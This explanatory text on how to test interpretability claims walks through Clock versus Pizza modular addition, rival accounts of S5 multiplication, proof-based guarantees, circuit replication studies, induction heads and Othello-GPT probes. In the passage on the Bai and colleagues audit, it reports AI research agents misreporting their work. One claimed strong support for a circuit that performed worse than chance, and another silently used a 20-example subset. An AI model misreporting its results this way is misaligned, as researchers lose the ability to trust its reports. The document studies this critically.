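The midpoint lies on the line through the centre at half the angle of the sum, so its direction is enough to work out the answer. Its distance from the centre depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are, and this distance carries through to the logits:

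$$\text{Pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The two formulas give the same ranking of answers unless the first factor is zero. Accuracy therefore can't separate them, and neither can a check that the logits form a cosine with its peak at $a+b$. They differ in how strongly they favour the right answer. On a 12-hour dial with $k = 1$, these four sums all equal 2:

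| Sum | $a - b$ | Right answer's logit, Clock | Right answer's logit, Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the two numbers are on opposite sides of the dial, so their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. A network can avoid this failure by using several frequencies, because a pair that is hard at one frequency may be easy at another.

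To find out which algorithm a network uses, a researcher can record the correct answer's logit for every input pair $(a, b)$ and group the pairs by $a-b$. If the logit varies about as much within the groups as it does overall, the difference between the inputs doesn't matter, as expected under the Clock algorithm. If the logit is nearly constant within each group but varies between groups, the network fits the Pizza algorithm. The researcher can also make small changes to the vectors for $a$ and $b$. In the Pizza algorithm, the same change to either vector has the same effect, because only their average matters, while in the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one vector depends on the other.

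The Pizza networks refute the broader claim that networks of this kind learn the Clock algorithm, but they don't show that Nanda and colleagues misread their own networks. *The Clock and the Pizza* reports that networks switch sharply between the two algorithms as their width and attention strength vary. Some networks combine several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm, so the two algorithms weren't the only possibilities.

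### Three accounts of group multiplication

In the next case, researchers disagreed about networks trained on the same task with the same architecture. Each network is given two of the 120 permutations (reorderings) of five items and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying both in turn. Mathematicians call this multiplication in the group $S_5$. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which add a number from each input and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

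In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation $a$ as a matrix $\rho(a)$, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. In their account, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by the sum of the diagonal entries of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. This sum is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when $c$ is the right answer. The Clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

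They had four lines of evidence from their main network:

- **Outputs:** The scores predicted from two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Keeping only this part of the logits reduced the network's test loss by 70%.
- **Weights:** The network's input tables consisted almost entirely of entries from the same two kinds of matrix.
- **Neurons:** Chughtai and colleagues could recover $\rho(ab)$ from the hidden layer almost exactly.
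- **Ablations:** Removing the larger of the two $\rho(ab)$ matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ there made no difference.

This is good evidence about what enters and leaves the hidden layer, but it doesn't show how the neurons multiply matrices when they can only add two numbers and set negative sums to zero. Chughtai and colleagues worked out this step explicitly only for matrices with a single entry. In the neurons that handle larger matrices, $\rho(ab)$ accounted for just 11.3% of the variation.

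In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup and reached what they call "completely different conclusions". The number that a neuron receives from one input could have taken 120 different values, one for each permutation. They found that for almost every neuron it took only a few, and that the permutations with the same value formed a coset, a type of set from group theory. One such set contains every permutation that moves item 1 to position 5.

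In their explanation, a neuron tests whether the combined permutation belongs to such a set, for example the permutations that move item 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves item 1 to some position, and the second has to move whatever is in that position to position 5. The neuron assigns a number to each of the five possible intermediate positions, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The first permutation contributes the number for the position where it puts item 1, and the second contributes minus the number for the position whose item it moves to position 5. If the positions match, the sum is zero and the neuron doesn't fire. So if it fires, the combined permutation doesn't move item 1 to position 5. With enough tests of this kind, only one possible answer remains.

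Stander and colleagues also ran causal experiments on the proposed circuit. They concluded that it is very hard to be confident about an interpretation even in a setting this simple.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, tested the existing accounts by trying to prove from them how accurate the networks are. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Wu who replied to Makelov.) Their method has four steps:

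1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate how far the right answer's logit is ahead of any other in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could fall short of that lead.
4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible shortfall. The real network must get all of these right.

If the idealised network favours the right answer by 5 and the real network's margin can be at most 3 smaller, the right answer still wins, but if the margin could be 6 smaller, it might not. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. A false explanation can't raise that minimum above the true accuracy, and it usually lowers it, because an idealised network built on a false explanation tends to be far from the real one.

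Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give the exact accuracy without any explanation. Wu and colleagues therefore also required the proof to be faster than trying every pair. A good explanation saves work by showing that many cases are the same.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$, and the coset account gave a guaranteed accuracy of 0% for all of them because it isn't specific enough. Many sets of numbers cancel when the positions match, but some of them also nearly cancel when the positions don't match, which would make the neuron useless. The account also doesn't determine the output weights and leaves out the network's bias term. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because that account treats the multiplication in the hidden layer as a black box.

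They found a third account by looking at which combinations of matrix entries each neuron uses. The neurons rely on a small set of vectors $B$ that the matrices only rearrange, so that $\rho(g)$ turns each vector in the set into another member of it. For the most common matrices in $S_5$, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The score for answer $z$ on inputs $x$ and $y$ is

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b' \in B} b^{\top} \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^{\top}(b - b')\big]$$

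where $a$ is a fixed vector. For the right answer, $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$ is the identity, so the first part of each term is just the dot product of $b$ and $b'$. This is largest when $b = b'$, but then the ReLU part is zero, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties. A wrong answer rearranges the vectors, and some large dot products then coincide with positive ReLU values. The score depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so checking one pair of inputs in the idealised network covers them all.

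Using this account, Wu and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Computing the guarantee took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. For about half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. When they inspected these networks, they found that many did depart from the account, for example because $a$ was not constant. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

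The third account also explains why networks learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another kind of the same size. This had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues, who had expected networks to prefer smaller matrices. The smallest suitable set of vectors has 5 members for the common kind and 10 for the rare one. A circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so it needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare one.

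Both earlier teams' observations were correct. Chughtai and colleagues reported that the numbers each neuron receives are built from the entries of one kind of matrix, and Stander and colleagues reported that these numbers are constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a function with both properties must have the form given in their own account. Chughtai and colleagues went wrong by inferring an algorithm from correct findings about inputs, outputs and stored quantities when nobody had tested the algorithm's central step.

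Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's causal experiments on a network they knew could not fit the coset account. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so the experiments could not have shown that the account was false for that network. In a proof, a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against it, because the researchers may have used an unnecessarily pessimistic estimate.

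### Choosing an experiment on which rivals disagree

In both cases, the decisive step was finding a quantity for which the rival explanations predict different values. A researcher can look for one by writing down what each explanation predicts before running an experiment.

For example, the S-Inhibition Heads in the IOI circuit steer the Name Mover Heads away from one name, and their signal could encode either the name itself or its position. Suppose a researcher patches this signal from a donor sentence into "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

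| Donor sentence | Prediction if the signal is a name | Prediction if the signal is a position |
|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | avoid "Mary", so answer "John" | avoid the first name, so answer "John" |
| "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | avoid "John", so answer "Mary" | avoid the first name, so answer "John" |

The first donor changes the answer under both explanations, so even a large effect from it would not show which is right. The second donor separates them. Makelov and colleagues used donors of this second kind in their residual-stream patches, which moved the model's answer to "John". This favours the position explanation. The signal could also contain both kinds of information, in which case the second donor would have a weaker effect than the first.

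He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, work out how many trials such a choice needs. They measure how different the results of an experiment would be, on average per trial, under the true mechanism and under the most similar mechanism that would make the claim false. They call this quantity the information distance, $D^*$. If it is zero, no amount of data from that kind of experiment can establish the claim. If it is positive, a test that is sure to confirm a true claim, and has at most a probability $\alpha$ of confirming a false one, needs on average at least

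$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. Suppose an explanation predicts that a patch will change the answer 90% of the time, and its rival predicts 50%. The distance is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the minimum is about 8 trials. If the rival predicts 85%, the minimum is about 275. Finding a better experiment can save far more work than collecting more data.

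He and colleagues constructed two small networks, one with feedback loops and the other a simple chain, that give the same outputs with the same probabilities at a chosen delay. Trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay can't tell them apart, however many are run. Recording one internal unit as well gives odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds in about four.

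He and colleagues also tested claims about seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They counted a set of attention heads as sufficient if replacing those heads' outputs with their outputs from a donor prompt made the model prefer the donor's answer in more than, say, 90% of cases. They registered claims such as "at most three heads are sufficient", along with the number of trials they expected to need. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. For 89% of the confirmed claims, the number of interventions fell within the predicted range.

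The wording of a claim strongly affects how much work it takes to test. To show that some set of at most three heads is sufficient, a researcher needs only one example. Showing that no smaller set is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller set, and ruling out all pairs of heads took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions. Papers that refer to "the circuit" often make both claims, although they may have evidence only for the first. Taking the result from a batch of prompts at face value is also common but risky. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice confirmed it 38% of the time with 100 prompts.

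These methods control errors from limited data, but they don't produce rival explanations that researchers haven't considered. Confirming that three heads are sufficient also doesn't show what those heads compute.

### Descriptions at different levels

Two descriptions can sound incompatible and both be true. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small has 26 heads, while He and colleagues report that three heads are sufficient. The 26 heads reproduce the behaviour when all the other heads are replaced by averages. The three heads can transfer a different answer while the rest of the model runs normally. Neither result refutes the other because they come from different tests.

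Clock and Pizza networks also share a description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) relates both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that a whole number below 15 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In one Pizza network that adds modulo 59, a neuron with frequency 15 responds strongly to numbers about four apart (59/15 ≈ 3.9). Other frequencies have other spacings, so each group of neurons that share a frequency favours its own evenly spaced set of answers. The right answer is the one that all the groups favour. The paper finds the same pattern in a Clock network.

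This description doesn't specify how the logits depend on $a-b$, so it is compatible with both the Clock and Pizza algorithms, and evidence for it can't support one over the other. The two algorithms imply different dependences on $a-b$, so they can't both fully explain the same logits.

A researcher can check whether two descriptions are rivals by comparing what they predict for the same experiment on the same parts of the network. If the predictions conflict, at least one description is wrong. If one description makes no prediction because it leaves out the relevant detail, the two are probably at different levels. The level of a description therefore belongs in the claim's stated scope, along with the inputs and networks it covers.

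### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own results. If an explanation predicts what a network will do and lets people control it, it may not matter that other explanations do so equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues read part of the defence of DAS as a version of this argument, in which a direction that predicts and changes the model's behaviour is useful even if the network doesn't normally use all of it.

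It doesn't matter which of two rival explanations is right if they agree about everything someone wants to predict or change. Someone who only needs a network's answers to addition problems can use either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm. But predicting which problems the network will get wrong after slight damage requires the right one, because a Pizza network has much smaller margins on some pairs of numbers than on others.

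Usefulness is also a demanding standard, and some rival explanations fail it. Sutter and colleagues' flexible mappings predicted the effects of swaps almost perfectly for familiar names, but not for new ones. Anyone who relies on the pragmatic reply should therefore state the intended uses and test the explanation on them. This is hardest for safety audits, which often aim to predict behaviour in untested situations. Two explanations that agree on every available test may lead to opposite predictions in those situations.

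## Repeating the analysis and adding independent evidence

An interpretation can pass every test in one study and still depend on a coding error, a lucky choice of settings or a peculiarity of one model. Repeating the work can reveal this, but which claim a failed replication refutes depends on what the second researcher kept the same.

| What the second researcher does | What a failure refutes | What it leaves open |
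|---|---|---|
| Reruns the same analysis on the same model and data | The claim that the described procedure gives the reported result | Whether the interpretation is true, since a corrected analysis might still support it |
| Changes settings that a competent analyst could have chosen differently | The claim that the result doesn't depend on those settings | Which settings, if any, give the right answer |
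| Repeats the analysis on another model | The claim that the interpretation also covers that model | Whether it is true of the original model |

A successful rerun can also mislead, because running the same code again repeats any mistake in it. A matching number shows that the report is accurate, but it is very little evidence about whether the interpretation is true.

### What a rerun can catch

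Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) audited 30 interpretability projects in *The Story is Not the Science*, running the code as well as reading the reports. AI research agents produced 20 of the projects, ten replicating published work and ten addressing open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human researchers produced the other ten. A human expert and an automated auditor built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, independently applied the same checklist to each project.

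One agent, asked to find the circuit for the IOI task, reported that the results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its proposed circuit scored −4.2% of the model's performance, which is worse than guessing. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. Another agent proposed a circuit for handling unanswerable questions, but ablating that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation.

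The auditor found insufficient justification in 7 of the 30 projects (23.3%). In 24 projects (80%), the key results had no error bars, confidence intervals or statistical tests. This was true of all 20 projects by agents and 4 of the 10 by people.

The checklist item behind the first figure also covers unexplained design choices, so the figure is not the share of false conclusions. The scoring was also strict, because a project failed an item if any one of three audit runs failed it. When Bai and colleagues required two of the three runs to agree, the rate of missing statistics was still 80%. The auditor found 67 of the 87 problems that the human experts found, and 51 that they had missed. Each project had only one expert checker, who was also an author of the study. The sample was 30 projects that the team chose itself, so the rates may not hold across the field.

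An agent studying how a model completes acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 between the outputs of the circuit it proposed and those of the model. An auditor reran the analysis on the full dataset and got 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The reported figure is therefore wrong for the whole dataset, but this doesn't count against the circuit, which does slightly better on the full data.

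### Seven choices and 7,561 circuits

Rerunning the code can't show whether a different but equally reasonable analysis would have led to another conclusion. To find out, Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small thousands of times, and varied seven choices:

- the quantity that the search uses to rank connections
- the kind of ablation
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations
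- the metric for judging the circuit
- the threshold that determines how large the circuit is
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which determines the sample of prompts

Mahale took every option from published work and registered the plan before running the main experiment. One of the seven search methods crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the results cover the other 7,561.

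A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement, of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether few or many components are involved. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends on many components, mainly in early layers. The second most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a few components, mainly in late layers.

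| What the analysts agree on in advance | Pairs that still give different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| The random seed | 73.1% |
| The kind of ablation | 70.1% |
| The metric for judging the circuit | 59.4% |
| The size of the circuit | 27.5% |

Mahale concludes that circuits found this way are not yet fit to serve as regulatory evidence, which would require at least 80% of defensible analyses to give the same statement. The searches do still find something, since at a fixed size, random circuits gave different statements 42.3% of the time. The study covers one model and one task, and a registered replication on Pythia-160m had not yet run when the paper appeared in August 2026.

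The circuits themselves also differed, with the median pair sharing only 4% of their combined edges. Much of this difference comes from their sizes, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Mahale's counts for each size imply that in about 47% of pairs, one circuit was at least 25 times as large as the other. Those pairs could not have shared more than 4% of their combined edges even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

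Circuits with different edges could still do the same thing, so Mahale compared which sentences each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given their accuracies. They scored 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale takes this as evidence that the circuits do not implement the same mechanism.

About a third of the circuits had only ten edges, and circuits that small chose the right name about 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They aren't credible alternatives to the published circuit, even though they passed the threshold, and their answers could hardly agree more often than chance would predict. But small circuits don't explain the whole result, because the score stayed below 0.05 at every size, including sizes at which the circuits were about 95% accurate.

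### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the method fixed and changed only the words in the prompts. In their copying task, the model sees a sequence like "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, and has to predict "D". They sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a mixed control set. They searched for a circuit three times in each of these five conditions for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

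In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands shared 37% of their combined edges, and circuits from the same band shared only 39%. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search on a new sample of words, so the low overlap between bands is weak evidence that the model copies rare and common words differently.

The differences also had little effect on performance. A circuit did as well on another sample from the same band as on the sample used to find it. Edges that appeared in only one band's circuits improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as they did on that band. In every model but the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. These shared edges involve a disproportionate number of the heads that perform the standard induction mechanism.

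Makou and colleagues tested whether their method could detect different mechanisms, since a method that couldn't would give the same results whether or not the mechanisms differed. They used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations had already confirmed that the two rules used different components in six of these networks. The method detected the difference in both the edges and the behaviour.

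However, the circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer words were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common words were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They also report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. At the accuracies they report, circuits with unrelated errors would agree on about 79% to 92%, so neither study has shown that different circuits fail on the same inputs.

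The two studies are compatible. Makou and colleagues chose their threshold so that the circuits would do the task, whereas Mahale included every setting that the software's users might defend. Both found that a single search doesn't identify a unique set of edges, as Méloux and colleagues had found by enumerating explanations of tiny networks. These results refute claims that a particular list of edges is *the* circuit. Refuting a claim about the mechanism requires more evidence, because two lists with few edges in common may describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

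### Do smaller models plan their rhymes?

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes before it writes a line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model ends the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the newline before the second line. Suppressing these features and injecting one for "green" changed the ending only when done at the newline. In a separate test on 25 poems, injecting a feature for another word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

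The model and the features are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat this experiment exactly. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried a similar one on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. It used features from openly available cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but have features that can write to several later layers. Jacopin split the original finding into three claims and tested them in seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

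| Part of the original finding | Result in the open models |
|---|---|
| The intervention works at only one position | Reproduced in all seven combinations, but strong enough to change the text in only two |
| That position is the newline | Not reproduced: the effective position was the last token before the rhyme word or, in one combination, the token before that |
| Features for the planned rhyme are active at the newline | Not found |

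The result that reproduced is weak evidence of planning. Random features also had their strongest effect at the last token, although the effect was much smaller. An intervention there acts directly on the next word, so one would expect a single effective position even if the model improvises.

These prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, which left the model nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore ran a second experiment in which the prompt ended at the newline and the model wrote the whole line. In one Gemma model, injecting "around" at the newline made it the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the effect did not last until the rhyme. The number of lines ending in "around" or a word that rhymes with it rose from 21 to 38, but without the lines ending in "around" itself, the rise was only from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance.

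Jacopin also counted rhymes with "around" in only the lines that didn't contain the word. The count fell from 17 without the intervention to none with it. But only 17 of the 720 altered lines lacked the word, and at the normal rate fewer than one of those would have rhymed with it. The comparison therefore doesn't support Jacopin's inference that the intervention removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself.

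A third experiment didn't depend on finding the right features. Jacopin took two poems that were identical up to the newline except for the last word of the third line, and copied the newline's activations at every layer from the first poem to the second. If the newline controlled the rhyme, the second poem's fourth line should have rhymed with the first poem's word. This happened in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch, a difference that chance could explain. The experiment could have detected a rate of 1.4%. It covered only Gemma 2 2B, because the Llama model rarely rhymed on these prompts.

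None of this refutes the original finding, which is about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the open models, and Hanna and Ameisen reported in 2026 that planning in the Qwen3 family gets stronger with scale. If small models don't plan, Jacopin would have got the same results whether or not Haiku does. The methods also differed. Lindsey and colleagues traced a finished rhyme back to the features that had caused it, while Jacopin looked for features that promote rhyming words and could have missed a plan in another form.

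Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition and says it refutes nothing. But the result is evidence against the broad claim that any language model able to rhyme chooses its rhymes at the newline, and the patching experiment makes that evidence fairly strong for Gemma 2 2B.

### Six arguments for induction heads

Researchers often support an interpretation with several kinds of evidence instead of repeating one experiment. This works only if the results would not all be wrong for the same reason.

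Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, gave six arguments that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning means using information in the prompt to make better predictions, without any change to the model's weights.

| Argument | Evidence | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Induction heads form in the same short stage of training in which in-context learning improves sharply | Something else may form at the same time |
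| Shifted timing | Changing the architecture so that the heads form at a different point shifts the improvement too | The change may also shift other mechanisms |
| Ablation | Removing the heads from small models greatly reduces in-context learning | Large models may work differently |
| Generality | Some heads that copy exact sequences also seem to handle more abstract patterns | Examples don't show how much of the learning depends on them |
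| Plausibility | The mechanism in small models could be extended to more general tasks | Large models may not have extended it |
| Continuity | Related measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones | The mechanism could still change |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six arguments that induction heads may be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers, but the arguments are not all independent. The first three use the same score for in-context learning, which measures how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. If this score is a poor measure of how well a model learns a task from examples, all three arguments are poor evidence about that ability. The argument from continuity extends the other five to large models, so any errors in those five also affect it.

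Olsson and colleagues acknowledged much of this. They rated their evidence for large models as "medium" and correlational, and warned of possible confounds. They said they preferred their score to performance on particular tasks because it is more general and doesn't depend on which tasks a researcher picks.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a different measure. They gave each of 12 models (70 million to 7 billion parameters) ten examples of a task and scored its answer to an eleventh. They compared induction heads with function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. Researchers identify function vector heads by giving the model examples with shuffled answers and checking whether inserting a head's average output from correct examples restores the right answer.

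Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap was wider in larger models. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy somewhat, but a typical function vector head also scores higher on induction than 90% to 95% of the heads in its model. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of function vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with over a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads.

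Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons why earlier studies reached a different conclusion, and they consider the first the most important. Those studies used a different measure, did not control for the correlation between the two kinds of head, and often focused on small models. On the score from 2022, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed with size. The new results are strong evidence against the claim that induction heads drive learning from examples in the larger models tested, but they don't refute the claim about the score that Olsson and colleagues measured.

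The comparison somewhat favours function vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on tasks with examples, but selected induction heads for where they attend in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used separate tasks for selecting and testing the heads, which prevents direct leakage, but a head chosen for improving one such task is likely to help with others. Induction heads may also matter during training, since many function vector heads started out as induction heads.

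### When several results count as several

To judge whether results are independent, a researcher can look for a single mistake that would produce all of them even if the claim were false. The mistake might be in the prompts, the metric, the kind of ablation or the code.

The three observations about the Name Mover Heads do fairly well by this standard. The attention weights measure where the heads read from, and the copying test measures what they write, so an error in one measurement wouldn't produce the other result. But all three observations come from sentences built on the same 15 templates, so they are good evidence about those sentences but could all be misleading about ordinary text.

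Bayes' rule shows how much independence matters. The likelihood ratio of a result is the probability of getting it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. If 75% of true claims and 15% of false ones would pass a test, then passing has a likelihood ratio of 5. For independent tests, the ratios multiply:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{LR}_1 \times \text{LR}_2 \times \text{LR}_3$$

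Suppose the odds are even before testing, and the claim passes three such tests. If the tests are independent, each multiplies the odds by 5, so the odds become 125 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If all three depend on one artefact, so that passing the first guarantees passing the others, the second and third add nothing and the odds are only 5 to 1, or about 83%.

Suppose the claim then fails a fourth test, which the artefact doesn't affect, and that 5% of true claims and 70% of false ones would fail it. The failure has a likelihood ratio of 1/14. In the first case, the odds fall to 125/14, about 8.9 to 1, and the claim is still about 90% likely to be true. In the second, they fall to 5/14, about 0.36 to 1, and the claim is only about 26% likely to be true.

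Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an artefact that makes a claim pass all three tests whether or not it is true, and that the tests are otherwise independent. Each test on its own still passes 75% of true claims and 15% of false ones. A true claim then has a 43% chance of passing all three tests and a false claim has a 5.1% chance, so the combined likelihood ratio is only 8.4.

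| | Independent tests | 5% chance of a shared artefact | Fully shared artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three passes | 125 to 1 (99%) | 8.4 to 1 (89%) | 5 to 1 (83%) |
| After the failed test | 8.9 to 1 (90%) | 0.6 to 1 (38%) | 0.36 to 1 (26%) |

Even a small risk of a shared artefact removes most of the benefit of having three tests, because a false claim is far more likely to pass all three because of one artefact than because of three separate accidents. The probabilities here are invented, and researchers rarely know the real ones. But they can often tell whether a ratio is close to 1, as it is for Jacopin's results when the claim is about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

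The calculation also helps researchers choose the next experiment. Repeating the ablations of induction heads in more models, still using the same score, would not have reduced the shared risk. Measuring accuracy on few-shot tasks removed that risk and gave a different answer.

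## Deciding what a failed test refutes and reporting it

When a prediction fails, at least one of the things it was based on is false, but the failure doesn't show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in 1906. An experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, because getting from the hypothesis to a prediction takes further assumptions, for example about how the instruments work. With $H$ for the claim, $A_1$ to $A_n$ for these auxiliary assumptions and $P$ for the prediction,

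$$(H \wedge A_1 \wedge \dots \wedge A_n) \Rightarrow P$$

so if $P$ is false, then $H$ or at least one of the assumptions is false too.

In interpretability, the auxiliary assumptions include that the code has no bugs, that an ablation removes only what it should, and that the researcher is looking for the right variable. A well-known mistake about Othello-GPT came from looking for the wrong variable.

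### The board that linear probes could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network's only input is the list of moves so far, from which it predicts a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, so the researchers looked for signs that it keeps track of the board.

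Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of tiles at every layer of the network, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer of the network. Li and colleagues inferred that if the network represents the board, it doesn't do so in a simple linear form.

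The failed prediction assumed that the network stores the board linearly and that it stores the discs as black and white. Li and colleagues gave up the assumption of linearity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead gave up the assumption about colour. They trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), and the accuracy rose to 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports the same kind of encoding, and points out that the rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are the current player's and which are the opponent's.

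The change of variable also explains why the first probes failed. Let $s$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A disc's colour is the product $st$, which is 1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can only add multiples of $s$ and $t$, and no such sum has the right sign for all four combinations. A probe with a hidden layer can calculate the product.

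In the original figures, always guessing "empty" gives an error rate of 47%, so about 47% of tiles have a disc on them. A probe that identified every occupied tile but picked colours at random would be wrong on about half of the occupied tiles, or about 23.5% of all tiles. The linear probes' error rates ranged from 20.4% to 23.1%, so they had probably learned where the discs were but very little about their colour.

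| How the network stores a disc's owner or colour | Linear probe for black/white | Probe with hidden layer for black/white | Linear probe for mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearly, as black/white | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| Linearly, as mine/yours | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Non-linearly | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Best accuracy that Nanda and colleagues report | 75.0% | 98.7% | 99.6% |

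Li and colleagues had the results in the first two columns, which rule out the first row but don't distinguish the second row from the third.

Much of their paper still held. They had also edited the activations until the probe decoded a different board, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on that board. Nanda and colleagues achieved the same by adding a single vector at each layer. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without an edit, 0.12 with the original method, and 0.10 with the simpler one.

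A linear probe still can't read black and white from this network. Nanda and colleagues compare this to finding a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. One could call it a non-linear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, and the second description is more natural if the network uses the neuron to calculate gravity. Anyone who claims that a network stores something linearly therefore has to name the variable.

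Later work has extended the broader hypothesis to other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. In some cases, the models could identify the right board positions with up to 99% accuracy, without any examples that paired moves with positions. This result covers the layout of the board but not which player owns each disc.

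### Finding the false assumption

A researcher whose prediction has failed can look for the cause in four steps:

1. Run the same code on a network whose mechanism is already known.
2. List the auxiliary assumptions and change them one at a time.
3. Find a rival explanation that would account for the failure, and run an experiment for which it and the original claim make different predictions.
4. Work out which part of the claim the results contradict, and keep the rest.

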